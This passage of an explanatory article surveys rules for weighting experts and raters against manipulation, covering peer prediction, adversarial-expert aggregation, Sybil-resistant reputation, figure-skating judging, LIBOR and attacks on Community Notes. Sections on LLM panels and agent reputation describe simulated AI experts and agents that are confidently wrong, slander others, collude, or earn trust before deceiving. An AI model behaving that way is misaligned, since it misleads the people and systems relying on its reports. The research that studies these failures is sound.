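The first algorithm leaves a pattern in the answers that organisers could look for, but Strada and Kułakowski found the second harder to detect. Because both algorithms require the expert to know her honest answers in advance and have time to calculate, Strada and Kułakowski recommend keeping outsiders away from the experts and limiting the time for each decision. A later paper, *Establishing a leader in a pairwise comparisons method* (Szybowski, Kułakowski and colleagues, 2024), presents two more attack algorithms, which make two chosen options tie so that the attacker can decide which one leads.

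Weighting by closeness can also remove most of the new information that one expert brings. For example, four engineers rely on an old survey and put the chance of a flood at 20 per cent, while a fifth has read a new survey and correctly says 60. The plain average is 28. If the closest expert gets five times the weight of the furthest, as in the AHP example, the fifth engineer gets 5 per cent of the weight and the group's figure drops to 22.

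Now one of the first four, who would like a higher figure for business reasons, reports 30 instead of 20. The average becomes 30, the same as her report, so she receives the largest weight, 29 per cent. The engineer who read the new survey gets 6 per cent. The group's figure rises to 25, which happens to be nearer the truth, but the liar would have got the same weight if the survey had been wrong. That engineer could also gain influence by toning down her own report, but then nobody would learn what the survey found.

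### Paying for reports that predict other reports

A group can use colleagues' reports to score an expert without rewarding conformity. In *peer prediction*, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the organisers use an expert's report to predict what another expert will say, and score the first expert on how accurate that prediction is.

Suppose that one levee in ten is weak, and that two engineers inspect the same levee independently and are each right 80 per cent of the time. An engineer who finds it weak should still expect her colleague to call it sound, because most levees are. If the organisers paid for agreement, she would say "sound". Under peer prediction, the organisers use her report to calculate the probability that her colleague will say "weak", which is 38 per cent if she says "weak" and 22 per cent if she says "sound". They apply the quadratic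 penalty to that probability, using the colleague's report as the outcome. If her colleague is honest, she expects a penalty of 0.237 for telling the truth and 0.265 for lying, so she does better to report the weakness even though she expects her colleague to disagree.

This works only if the organisers know how common weak levees are and how accurate the engineers are, and the engineers share those beliefs. The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organisers to know any of this. Each expert gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. She scores well if her answer is more common than the group predicted, and earns a second score for the accuracy of her prediction. A minority answer can therefore score higher than the majority one. If everyone expects 20 per cent to say "weak" and 30 per cent do, those who said "weak"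 earn log(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, and those who said "sound" earn log(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large enough group whose members start from the same assumptions and differ only in what they have observed.

Both guarantees that honesty is best hold only if everyone else is honest. There are other equilibria, and some give experts better scores. If both engineers always say "sound" without looking at the levee, each has a penalty of only 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 if both are honest. Neither can lower her penalty by changing only her own report, and the organisers learn nothing. Under the truth serum, the honest equilibrium gives an average score at least as high as any other, but it is still an equilibrium for everyone to give the same answer and predict that everyone will do so.

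Real people find these equilibria. In *Trick or Treat: Putting Peer Prediction to the Test* (Gao et al., 2014), online participants who repeatedly played a peer-prediction game learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Most people were consistently truthful, however, when their pay didn't depend on one another's reports.

In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a repair that uses several questions. It rewards two experts for agreeing about the same levee and subtracts a penalty for how often their answers match on different levees, so experts who always say "sound" earn nothing. But two engineers could still agree to call a levee weak only if it was built before 1960. Their answers would match on every levee and much less often across different ones, so they would earn a high reward by checking only the construction dates.

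An outside stake in the decision can also outweigh these payments, since lying raises the engineer's expected penalty in the levee example by only 0.028. If the organisers can find out the truth about even a few levees, they may do better to inspect those and pay the engineers according to the results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown argued in 2016 that adding peer prediction to such spot checks can increase the number of checks needed to keep people honest.

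## How much damage can a bad-faith minority do to a weighted group?

Rewards for honesty don't work on someone who wants the group to be wrong and doesn't care what she loses. A vendor who controls fifty review accounts, for example, can tolerate losing most of them. A group can only limit the harm that participants like this do.

On a single question, the harm depends on the aggregation rule and on how much weight the hostile experts hold. Suppose two saboteurs join the five levee engineers, whose honest reports are 10, 15, 20, 25 and 40 per cent, and both report 100. With equal weights, the plain average rises from 22 to 44 per cent, while the median rises only from 20 to 25. With four saboteurs, the average is 57 and the median is 40. Under a weighted median, hostile experts can't push the result outside the range of the honest reports if they hold less than half the weight, but they can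 choose the result if they hold more than half.

Credibility-based weighting therefore protects a group if it keeps the hostile experts' combined weight low. If they can earn more than an equal share of the weight, it leaves the group more vulnerable than equal weighting would.

### When the hostile share has a known limit

*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) looks for the rule that best limits the damage. In its model, a group uses experts' reports to estimate the probability of an event, and its error is the distance between that probability and the outcome. Each honest expert reports whether their evidence points to yes or no. The honest experts are equally accurate, but their mistakes may be correlated in any way. The hostile experts know the true answer, see every honest report and coordinate their own. Guo and Kong compare the group's error with that of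 an ideal observer who sees only the honest reports and knows how the honest experts' mistakes are correlated. The best rule is the one with the smallest excess error in the worst case.

If at most *k* experts are hostile and they make up a small enough share of the panel, the best rule is the *truncated mean*, which discards the *k* lowest and *k* highest reports and averages the rest.

Suppose two of ten experts are hostile, the honest ones are right 80 per cent of the time, and yes and no are equally likely. When the true answer is yes, the eight honest experts give 6.4 yes reports on average, and the two hostile experts say no. The plain average is 64 per cent, an error of 0.36, compared with 0.20 if no experts were hostile. The truncated mean discards two yes reports and two no reports, which leaves 4.4 yes reports out of 6, or 73 per cent, an error of 0.27.

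In general, if honest experts are wrong with probability *e* and a share γ of the panel is hostile, the worst-case excess error is

*e*(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ).

| Hostile share | Worst-case excess error when *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 20% | 0.27 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 |

At a hostile share of 37.5 per cent, the panel is worthless in the worst case, because its error of 0.50 is the same as that of a group that always announced 50 per cent. This limit rises with the honest experts' accuracy, from about 17 per cent if they are right 60 per cent of the time to about 47 per cent if they are right 95 per cent of the time. Enlarging the panel doesn't help if the hostile share stays the same, because the honest experts may all make the same mistakes.

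The group also has to know roughly how many saboteurs there are. In the example, discarding one or three reports from each end raises the worst-case error from 0.27 to about 0.32. If the group measures error by the quadratic penalty, the best rule also depends on how accurate the honest experts are and how common yes answers are. Guo and Kong prove that if the group doesn't know these figures, no rule can guarantee a better result than ignoring the experts. In the example, the best rule under this penalty never gives a probability below 27 or above 73 per cent.

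This result supports trimming more strongly than the one about strategic experts, who exaggerated about as much with light trimming as without it. But it covers only yes/no reports, which can't be exaggerated, and experts whose skill is known and equal, so the group has no reason to weight them unequally. Guo and Kong also show that a small hostile group can do serious damage when experts can give richer reports.

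Guo and Kong tested their rules on 100 image classifiers, each trained on a random 20,000 of 50,000 pictures to decide, for example, whether a picture showed a cat. They added up to 40 hostile classifiers, which always contradicted the honest majority. A randomised version of the truncated mean and a simple majority vote were each right about 96 per cent of the time. The honest classifiers were accurate enough that a hostile share of up to 29 per cent rarely changed the majority. When a few added classifiers answered at random instead, the plain average did better than Guo and Kong's rule for quadratic error, which guards against a much cleverer attack.

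### Making new raters earn their influence

A group that learns the outcomes can stay accurate with a much larger share of hostile members. Freeman and colleagues' betting-based rule has a regret bound that holds whatever anyone reports, so one reliably accurate expert is enough to keep the group's average error low in the long run. Over 10,000 forecasts, increasing the number of experts from ten to a million raises the maximum average regret per forecast only from 0.03 to 0.07, even if all the added experts are hostile.

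That rule needs a fixed list of experts who all start together, but a website gets new accounts every day. Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, designed a rule for this situation. They had in mind recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a user will like. Businesses have good reasons to attack these systems. A side market in paid votes grew up around the article-sharing site Digg, for instance.

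The influence limiter gives each rater a credit equal to a small starting allowance, plus all the improvement her ratings have made to the system's predictions, minus all the harm. Each rating changes the system's prediction for a target user. If that user later rates the same item, the system can work out whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Before using the rater's next rating, the system limits its effect so that it can do no more harm than her credit.

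If each account starts with an allowance of *c*/*n*, it can do at most *c*/*n* of net harm, so an attacker with *n* false accounts can do at most *c* in total. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami stress that this limit holds whatever the number or share of honest raters. Raters who want influence also have a reason to be honest, because they earn credit only by improving the predictions.

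Suppose every prediction starts at 50 per cent, and the system uses the quadratic penalty and limits the total harm from up to 1,000 false accounts to 1. A new rater's allowance is 0.001, so her first rating can move a prediction by only about a tenth of a percentage point. If she moves it in the right direction, her credit roughly doubles. A rater who is always right, and always moves the prediction as far as the system allows, needs 11 ratings before she can move a prediction from 50 to 100 per cent. If the same limit had to hold for a million false accounts, she would need about 21.

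This protection loses some of the information honest newcomers provide while they build up credit. Resnick and Sami prove that the total loss per honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*), and that any rule with the same guarantee must sometimes lose about as much. Someone who guesses at random can look well informed for a while, so a system that is slow to trust guessers must also be slow to trust real experts. No useful system can therefore withstand unlimited false accounts, because doing so would require ignoring every honest rater as well.

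The guarantee limits only *net* harm, so a rater who has earned credit by doing a lot of good can use it up doing harm on the one item she cares about most. The system also counts only the immediate effect of a rating. A rating can distort its results for items that other people rate later, and Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker who knows the algorithm can easily predict such effects.

### Protecting honest users who are outnumbered

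*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) gives a guarantee that holds even if most participants are hostile. In its model, users meet in pairs and decide whether to deal with each other, and each learns only how the deal turned out for herself. The feedback can be very noisy. For example, members of a community might do each other favours that often fail by chance, so the recipient can't tell a failed favour from one that nobody attempted.

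A central planner starts by letting every pair deal with each other. After each result, it slightly adjusts each pair's probability of dealing in future. It lowers this probability across divisions where one side seems to be exploiting the other, and raises it within groups that seem to benefit. These adjustments accumulate, so the planner can gradually learn complicated patterns of trust.

Christiano proves that any set of honest users will do nearly as well, in total, as if they had known one another from the start and dealt with nobody else. This holds for every such set at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can use the same system. The shortfall grows more slowly than the number of dealings. After *k* dealings per user, each dishonest user has reduced the honest users' total by at most an amount proportional to *k*^(2/3), and no protocol can guarantee that this loss grows more slowly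 than *k*^(1/2).

Suppose a quarter of the users are honest and the largest possible gain or loss from one dealing counts as 1. Ignoring constant factors, the average honest user's shortfall after 1,000 dealings is at most 400, or 0.4 per dealing. After a million dealings, the bound falls to 0.04 per dealing. These figures depend on the honest share of users, not on the size of the community.

The honest users can be a minority because the planner doesn't have to give everyone the same answer, and can let one group deal with a merchant while keeping another group away. A town council that needs one probability of a flood can't do this, and without track records it can't tell which camp is honest.

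The protocol also works when users choose films or restaurants instead of dealing with one another, but it only approves or rejects the options they propose and doesn't look for the best one. It assumes that honest users follow it even when they could gain by breaking it, and that the system can verify everyone's identity.

### False identities

That last assumption often fails online. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) reviews research on false identities. John Douceur showed that nobody can reliably prevent false identities without a central authority to vouch for people. Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no reputation score can resist them if it depends only on the pattern of endorsements and treats all accounts alike. This is because an attacker can copy the whole network using false accounts, and the copy of the most trusted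 account will score as well as the original.

Scores can resist false identities if they start from a few accounts that the organisers already trust and pass trust on through endorsements. This works as long as false accounts can't get many endorsements from honest ones, and the defence is weaker at the edges of a network. Organisers can also distrust all newcomers, but this penalises the honest ones too.

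The damage also depends on how a system chooses its weights. *Nearest-neighbour* recommenders give most influence to users whose past ratings resemble the target's, so a false account can gain influence by copying those ratings. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) find in theory and in data that such systems can be highly vulnerable to manipulation, while a class of methods they call linear is relatively robust.

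Prost proposes measuring several signs of credibility and using only the lowest. Suppose a researcher has one score for how much recognition her papers get and another for how trustworthy the people recognising them are. Each batch of fake endorsements raises her recognition score by 5 points and lowers her trust score by 10. If both scores start at 50, any fakes lower her overall score. If recognition starts at 40 and trust at 70, two batches bring both to 50, which raises her overall score from 40 to 50, but any further batches lower it.

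Prost proves that this works if the signals can be weighted, with weights that sum to one, so that no form of cheating raises their weighted average by more than it costs. An attacker's net gain under the minimum then can't exceed the gap between her highest and lowest honest scores. In the example, the gap is 30 and her gain is 10, before subtracting what she paid. If no such weights exist, some mix of cheating methods raises every signal by more than it costs, and the gain keeps growing with the amount of cheating. Cheap, well-respected accounts could have this effect, since buying them might raise both scores at once.

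A weighted average would also be safe with the right weights, but to find those weights the organisers would have to know how each trick affects each signal. Using the minimum doesn't require that knowledge. It can't make up for a badly chosen set of signals, though, and the proof assumes that the effects of cheating simply add up.

Prost tested the idea on synthetic data for a planned but unbuilt publishing network. The table shows how false endorsements changed the percentile rank of a newcomer with one strong paper, before any deduction for the endorsements.

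| How the system combines signals | 20 false endorsements | 400 false endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition only | +16 | +39 |
| Average | +15 | +42 |
| Geometric mean | −26 | −16 |
| Minimum | −60 | −62 |

Small attacks still worked under the minimum. Adding five computer-generated papers raised an account's rank by 1 to 3 points, because the system has to allow for a few papers that nobody cites.

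The system harmed some honest researchers. The correlation between honest researchers' rank and their true quality was 0.51 under the minimum and 0.62 under the average, falling to 0.31 and 0.49 where recognition was a weak guide to quality. About 5 per cent of honest accounts lost at least 10 points of rank because they looked suspicious. In a more varied population, this happened to 9.5 per cent of researchers with unusual but legitimate habits and 3.5 per cent of the others. The system also left 23 per cent of honest accounts with a lower rank than a new account would have had, so it relied on making new identities hard to obtain.

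The size of the hostile group also affects detection. A check that flags the most unusual 2 per cent of accounts can't catch most of a group that makes up 10 per cent, because each member looks less unusual when many others behave the same way. Prost therefore adds fixed limits based on what people can plausibly do, such as how fast they can read.

The simulated attackers each used one trick at a fixed intensity. Prost acknowledges that attackers who choose the best mix of tricks might change the comparison, particularly between the minimum and the geometric mean. Under both, no tested attack improved the attacker's rank, but the geometric mean judged honest accounts better than the minimum did.

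### Unreliable members on panels of language models

The influence limiter, Christiano's protocol and the theorems about hostile experts all allow for attackers who know the rule and respond to it. Most direct tests use simpler opponents. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) applied a method inspired by Cooke's classical model to language models answering multiple-choice exam questions. Each model gave a probability for every option. The researchers used a fifth of the questions in each subject to set the weights and tested the panel on the rest.

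Their formula is simpler than Cooke's. A model's weight in a subject is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct answers, so one confident mistake can greatly reduce its weight. If three good models each have a geometric mean of 0.6 and five bad ones each have 0.02, the bad ones make up 62.5 per cent of the panel but get only about 5 per cent of the weight.

Zheng and Zhang gradually added synthetic experts that answered at random, were confidently wrong, or always chose the same option. Majority voting and equal averaging became much less accurate as the share of bad experts grew. The Cooke-style weights held up best, but they did only modestly better than giving each expert one overall weight based on the same kind of score. These experts were bad at every subject, so an overall score was enough to identify them.

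The difference was larger when reliability varied by subject. In one test, the panel had three real language models and five synthetic experts that were usually reliable but confidently wrong about economics.

| Weighting method | Accuracy in economics | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|
| Equal averaging | 67.4% | 92.2% |
| Majority vote | 71.6% | 93.3% |
| One overall weight per expert | 84.7% | 94.6% |
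| Share of correct answers, by subject | 85.8% | 96.6% |
| Cooke-style score, by subject | 88.9% | 97.4% |

Weighting experts by their number of correct answers in each subject achieved most of the overall gain. Scoring their probabilities instead added 3.1 points in economics and less than 1 point overall. Setting separate weights for each subject also takes more data. On a panel of seven real models with no synthetic experts, the Cooke-style weights were less accurate than overall weights when there were five calibration questions per subject (85.9 against 86.5 per cent) and more accurate when there were fifty (87.4 against 86.8).

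The panel could cope with a bad majority because the bad experts behaved the same way on the calibration questions as on the test questions. They didn't adapt to the weighting rule, for example by earning trust on the calibration questions and then lying on the test questions.

Weighting can make a panel favour a wrong option that equal weights would not. Suppose five honest experts typically give the correct option 60 per cent, out of ten options, and two saboteurs have answered every calibration question correctly with complete confidence. Each saboteur then has a weight of 1, against 0.6 for each honest expert, so the two hold 40 per cent of the total weight. If both then put everything on the same wrong option on the question that matters, the panel gives that option 43 per cent and the correct one 36 per cent. With equal weights, the correct option would have received 43 per cent and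 the wrong one 32 per cent. The saboteurs make up only 29 per cent of this panel, less than half of the bad experts' share in the economics test.

### Simulated communities

*Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied a group that has no calibration questions and gets only noisy signs of the truth. The researchers simulated 100 people, each played by a language model, who voted over 30 rounds on how to divide resources between two scientific theories, one of which had been arbitrarily chosen as true. At the start, 70 people favoured the false theory and 30 favoured the true one, including 10 who were very hard to persuade otherwise.

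Under the proposed rule, people gain credibility when a public measure of support for their chosen theory rises, and they gain more if they backed it early. The measure gives more weight to increases in support that come from credible people, and penalises sudden surges that come from others. On average over ten runs, the group moved steadily to strong support for the true theory. When votes were equal or proportional to people's stakes, it moved further towards the false one.

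The original 70 were mistaken rather than hostile. In separate tests, He and colleagues added several kinds of attackers and varied their share of the population. Their rule withstood a larger share of attackers than stake-based voting did before accuracy collapsed. Its advantage was greatest under moderate noise, and every rule did badly under extreme noise.

The weighting is vulnerable because credibility depends on changes in support, which a coordinated group can produce on purpose. Rewarding people for the theories' observed progress instead would make manipulation harder, but in the simulations it led to worse decisions because progress was so noisy. The researchers did not test attackers who alternate between truth and deception to build up credibility, or groups that use bribes to coordinate their votes. They acknowledge that both attacks target the signal their rule depends on.

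In *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler system called Cairn, in which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they use. Cairn doesn't weight raters by credibility, so it shows what can happen without that protection. It averages ratings between 0 and 1, pulls the result towards 0.5 when there are few ratings, and halves the influence of old ratings every three days. A single rating of 0 lowers a new entry's score only from 0.5 to 0.46.

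The researchers ran each simulation 100 times with agents that followed fixed patterns of behaviour. One kind, the slanderers, gave every other agent a rating of 0. While slanderers were a clear minority, the system wrongly condemned almost no honest agents. When there were nearly as many slanderers as honest raters, it began to condemn nearly all the honest agents. Groups that praised their own members and slandered everyone else also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

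The failure is so sudden because all the honest agents' scores fall together. If honest raters give a perfect agent 1 and slanderers give it 0, its average falls steadily as the slanderers' share rises, to 0.6 when they supply 40 per cent of the ratings and 0.4 when they supply 60. If users distrust any agent that scores below 0.5, they stop trusting almost every honest agent at about the same time.

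Chard and colleagues did include agents that answered correctly for a while and then always gave wrong answers, and the system detected 95 per cent of them before the simulation ended. However, these agents rated others truthfully throughout. An agent that gave only one deliberately wrong answer would be much harder to catch. Under the formula used in the simulation, an agent with the equivalent of 20 recent perfect ratings has a score of 0.86, and one rating of 0 lowers it only to 0.83.

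Detection also depended on agents continuing to deal with partners they had reason to distrust. When agents chose partners at random, the system identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and 1 is perfect.) When they chose partners in proportion to their scores, F1 was 0.94. When they dealt only with partners that already had good scores, F1 fell to 0.07, because they never tried the others and so gathered no evidence against them.

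## How have these rules fared in judging panels, fact-checking and markets?

The attackers in most of those simulations used a fixed strategy. Sports judges, social-media users and traders can adapt to a rule, and some have had years to do so.

### Figure skating before and after 2002

Until 2002, figure skating decided its results by something close to a median. Each judge ranked the skaters, and a skater won if five of the nine judges placed her first, even if the other four placed her last. This rule gave a biased minority little influence but let any majority of the judges decide the result.

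In *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2012), the economist Eric Zitzewitz studied what happened when figure skating changed its rules after two scandals led it to do so. At the 1998 Winter Olympics, one judge taped another saying in advance how he would rank the skaters. At the 2002 Games, five judges allegedly agreed to put a Russian pair first, despite a consensus that a Canadian pair had skated better. The French judge at first said that her national federation had pressured her to support the Russians in exchange for a vote for a French couple in ice dancing, but she later withdrew this claim.

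A median resists collusion only among people who care about nothing except the result it decides. A judge who cares more about ice dancing than pairs can trade her vote in the pairs event for another judge's vote in ice dancing.

The International Skating Union (ISU) responded in the 2002–3 season by enlarging the panels, ending disclosure of which judge had given which mark, and starting to exclude some judges' marks at random. Over the next two seasons it introduced a new points system in which each jump or spin has a fixed base value, the judges mark how well the skater performs it, and a trimmed average combines their marks. On a panel of 12, for example, a random draw removed three judges and the trimmed average used the other nine.

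The ISU argued that anonymity would let a judge break a corrupt deal without her partners finding out, and that the random draw would force conspirators to recruit more judges. The draw adds little protection. If 12 judges decided by majority, seven could fix the result. With three of the 12 removed at random, conspirators would need eight judges to be certain of the result, but six would succeed half the time. The draw also makes results depend partly on luck. At the 2006 World Championships, the silver and bronze medallists in the pairs would have swapped places if every judge's marks had counted.

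### Measuring bias when the marks are anonymous

Researchers used to measure favouritism by comparing a judge's marks for a compatriot with the other judges' marks for the same performance. This became impossible when judges were made anonymous. The method also missed any favouritism that the other judges shared. If a judge adds 0.3 to a compatriot's mark and a deal leads each of the other eight judges to add 0.1, the measured bias is 0.2, which would raise the nine-judge average by only about 0.02. The average has actually risen by about 0.12.

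Zitzewitz instead compared the same skater's scores with and without a compatriot on the panel, using the model

score = *b* × (1 if a compatriot is on the panel, otherwise 0) + skater's usual level + usual level in that round + error.

The *compatriot-judge effect*, *b*, includes both the compatriot judge's own favouritism and any favours from the rest of the panel. In data from before the scandal, the compatriot judge's own marks accounted for only 25 to 30 per cent of the effect.

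The method assumes that skaters don't perform better when a compatriot is judging. This seems reasonable, because Zitzewitz found no effect on the base value of skaters' programmes or on deductions for obvious faults such as falls, and individual judges have no discretion over either. Allowing for the advantage of skating at home reduced the estimated bias by only about 10 per cent.

After the ISU hid the judges' marks, but before it changed the points system, skaters' advantage from having a compatriot on the panel was about 20 per cent larger than before the scandal. The increase was not statistically significant, but the average panel had grown from 8.4 to 11.1 judges, which should have diluted any one judge's influence. Under the new points system, the advantage in total scores was again slightly larger than before the scandal, even though judges had no discretion over about half of the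 variation in those totals. Skaters also scored slightly higher when compatriots were judging other disciplines at the same event, as one would expect if judges were still trading votes.

The ISU's reforms therefore probably failed to reduce bias, but the evidence that they increased it is weak. Anonymity may have discouraged vote trading while encouraging ordinary favouritism, and the anonymous data can't separate the two effects. The freeski federation kept its judges' discarded scores public, and bias there seems to have fallen, which is also evidence against secrecy. In 2016 the ISU voted to abolish anonymous judging.

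### Who chooses the judges

A panel gives equal weight to the judges on it and no weight to anyone else, so whoever selects the judges sets the weights. In ski jumping, the international federation selects judges for events such as the Olympics. Zitzewitz (2014), in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right*, found that the federation chose the least biased judges. In figure skating, national federations chose the most biased.

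Ski jumping judges favour their compatriots less in minor competitions than in major ones, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges do the opposite, perhaps because their federations are watching.

When a ski jumper has a compatriot on the panel, the other four judges mark him slightly lower than usual, which cancels out the compatriot's bias. In skating, however, a competitor with a compatriot on the panel gets higher marks from the other judges as well as from the compatriot.

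Selecting judges is the closest that either sport comes to credibility-based weighting. A judge who wants to work at the Olympics is influence-motivated, and her ambition makes her fairer if the people selecting her want fair results but more biased if they want medals. After the 2002 scandal, the ISU discussed choosing judges itself but apparently did not do so. Central selection may not fully explain ski jumping's better record. Zitzewitz suspects that the sports' cultures also matter, and a comparison of two sports can't separate the effects of culture from those of incentives.

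### LIBOR and the price of a small lie

The banks that set LIBOR, once the world's main interest-rate benchmark, had a lot of money at stake. Every working day, a panel of large banks reported the rates at which they thought they could borrow from other banks. The administrator discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the reports and averaged the rest. In 2012, British and American regulators fined Barclays for misreporting, and cases against other banks followed. Traders had asked colleagues who submitted the rates to shift them to benefit the traders' positions, and some had sought help from other banks.

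Even one bank could profit without having its false report counted. Suppose 16 banks' honest reports are 0.01 percentage points apart, and the bank with the eighth-lowest rate reports the highest one instead. The rule discards the false report, but a higher report from another bank replaces the honest one in the average, which rises by 0.00625 percentage points. On a three-month position of $10 billion, that increase would be worth about $156,000.

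During the financial crisis, banks had a second reason to lie. LIBOR's administrator published each bank's report under its name, and a high figure suggested that other lenders considered the bank risky, so some banks reported low figures to look healthier. Publishing names encouraged misreporting in this case, although it can shame judges into fairness. Reformers later delayed publication of the individual reports by three months, and regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with benchmarks based mainly on actual transactions.

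### How Community Notes finds agreement

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm then determines which notes everyone can see. Meta has adopted the same core algorithm.

A simple vote would let the larger political camp decide. The algorithm instead looks for support that political sympathy doesn't explain. It treats each rating as the sum of

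overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

The algorithm estimates each person's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It fits all these numbers to the ratings at the same time, with a penalty for large values, so people who usually agree end up with similar viewpoints.

Suppose the overall average is 0.17, and raters of average leniency have viewpoints of either +0.5 or −0.5. If everyone at +0.5 rates a note helpful and everyone at −0.5 rates it unhelpful, the best fit gives the note a viewpoint of 1 and a helpfulness of 0.33. Without the penalty, a thousand more supporters at +0.5 would not change these figures. If both groups rate the note helpful, its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.83. A note appears publicly only if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

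The penalty makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach the threshold. Laprevotte (2026) calculates in *Needs More Ratings* that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness to every note. In the example, eight unanimous ratings from both camps would leave the note just short of the threshold, and nine would be enough.

### How Community Notes weights its raters

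Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) point out in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that the existing Community Notes algorithm gives all raters equal influence after adjusting for viewpoint. They propose adding an estimate of each rater's quality. The existing algorithm does have one pass-or-fail credibility test. It ignores all of a rater's ratings if fewer than two-thirds of them match the notes' eventual status.

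In September 2022, the platform also began to score contributors on how often their ratings agreed with the final result. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), new contributors must reach a score of 5 before they can write notes. The platform has no set of correct answers to check ratings against, so it measures credibility by agreement with the group.

This may have led people to conform. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side of the main political divide fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and the viewpoints of those who remained moved towards the centre. Among 1,202 people who rated notes in both periods, the correlation between their actual ratings and those predicted from their viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also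 attracted relatively fewer notes.

Some of these people may have become fairer. Alimohammadi and colleagues think they were anticipating the majority's verdict, and found that people who had joined before the change shifted more than those who joined afterwards. However, Elon Musk bought the platform, then called Twitter, within weeks of the change, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out that his takeover contributed to the shift.

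The same researchers propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are consistent, after allowing for each note's quality and each rater's viewpoint. A rater could then disagree with the majority and keep her influence. In tests on past data, this weighting predicted ratings better than the platform's method. But it might not stop manipulators, because someone who always follows a party line is also very consistent.

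### Simulated attacks on the algorithm

In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran Community Notes' published code on simulated ratings because nobody knows which real raters are honest. Each simulated data set had 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with a realistic number of ratings per note. Some raters deliberately marked down notes that deserved to appear.

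The credibility filter removed most saboteurs while they were rare. When they reached about 12 per cent of raters and always misbehaved, they changed the notes' final status so often that their own ratings passed the two-thirds test. The filter then stopped working, and the algorithm published no helpful notes.

A coordinated group could also target one side's notes. A group making up about 20 per cent of raters suppressed all the helpful notes it targeted and barely affected the other side's. When honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, a group of only 5 per cent sometimes suppressed nine in ten of its targets.

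These results are about the algorithm and don't show that anyone has attacked X this way. The simulated saboteurs knew exactly how helpful each note was, while real ones would have to guess. X has more than a million raters, so 5 per cent would be tens of thousands of accounts. Such an attack would also be visible, since the share of targeted notes that appeared fell from about 20 per cent to 1 per cent in the simulation.

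In the simulations, the algorithm also failed to publish 30 to 40 per cent of helpful notes, even under favourable conditions with only honest raters. It missed only 1.3 per cent in a smaller test in which every rater rated every note. The algorithm works well when notes get plenty of ratings, but most real notes get few.

A much smaller group might be able to promote a single note. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford researchers and X's own team, used real ratings from the platform and found that accounts that appear to hold opposing views can create a false impression of agreement. As many as 10.7 per cent of notes with below-median scores could have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten added ratings each. The researchers tested this offline, on the core formula without the platform's other safeguards. None of the notes that the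 formula classed as unhelpful was this easy to promote.

### What the platform changed

X has added several defences to Community Notes. According to BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025), an update in May 2025 stopped ratings with suspiciously similar patterns from helping a note to appear. Selvam and colleagues describe other checks, which require a minimum number of helpful ratings from each side and recalculate scores without the most active 0.1 per cent of raters.

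The same team's research led to a further check. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes, and the algorithm now calculates a second score from those solicited ratings alone. If the two scores differ too much, the note doesn't appear. An attacker can't easily control which notes X asks their accounts to rate. If X asked 1 per cent of raters about each note, an attacker would need roughly a hundred times as many accounts.

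Every additional check can also delay honest notes. Earlier research cited by Alimohammadi and colleagues found that posts get about 50 per cent fewer reposts if a note appears within 12 hours, but less than 10 per cent fewer if it appears after about 48 hours. In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings.

Laprevotte has proposed another way to publish notes faster. X would publish a note if the ratings behind it were at least as strong as those behind five notes it had already published. The comparison would use eight measures, including the support, opposition and number of ratings from each side. The note would also have to qualify even with one additional strongly negative rating, and no rejected note could have equally strong ratings.

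Laprevotte tried this rule on 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026. It would have added 35,945 notes to the 91,670 that X published. Among raters whom X had sampled at random, 85.8 per cent of ratings for the added notes were favourable, compared with 90.8 per cent for the notes X published.

X would publish a note if either the old rule or the new one approved it. This would make notes harder to suppress, because an attacker would have to defeat both rules, but easier to promote, because satisfying either rule would be enough. In simulated attacks, a single established account could suppress 5.6 per cent of published notes, compared with 24.4 per cent under the core formula alone. But five such accounts could promote 17.7 per cent of pending notes, up from 4.0 per cent under the core formula. A stricter version of the rule reduced the share they could promote to 11.9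 per cent, but it also cut the number of added notes by almost half.

### Markets that weight opinions by money

In a prediction market, people buy shares that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 30 cents then implies a probability of 30 per cent. Someone who thinks the event is more likely than that can buy shares, which raises the price, and the more she spends, the more it rises.

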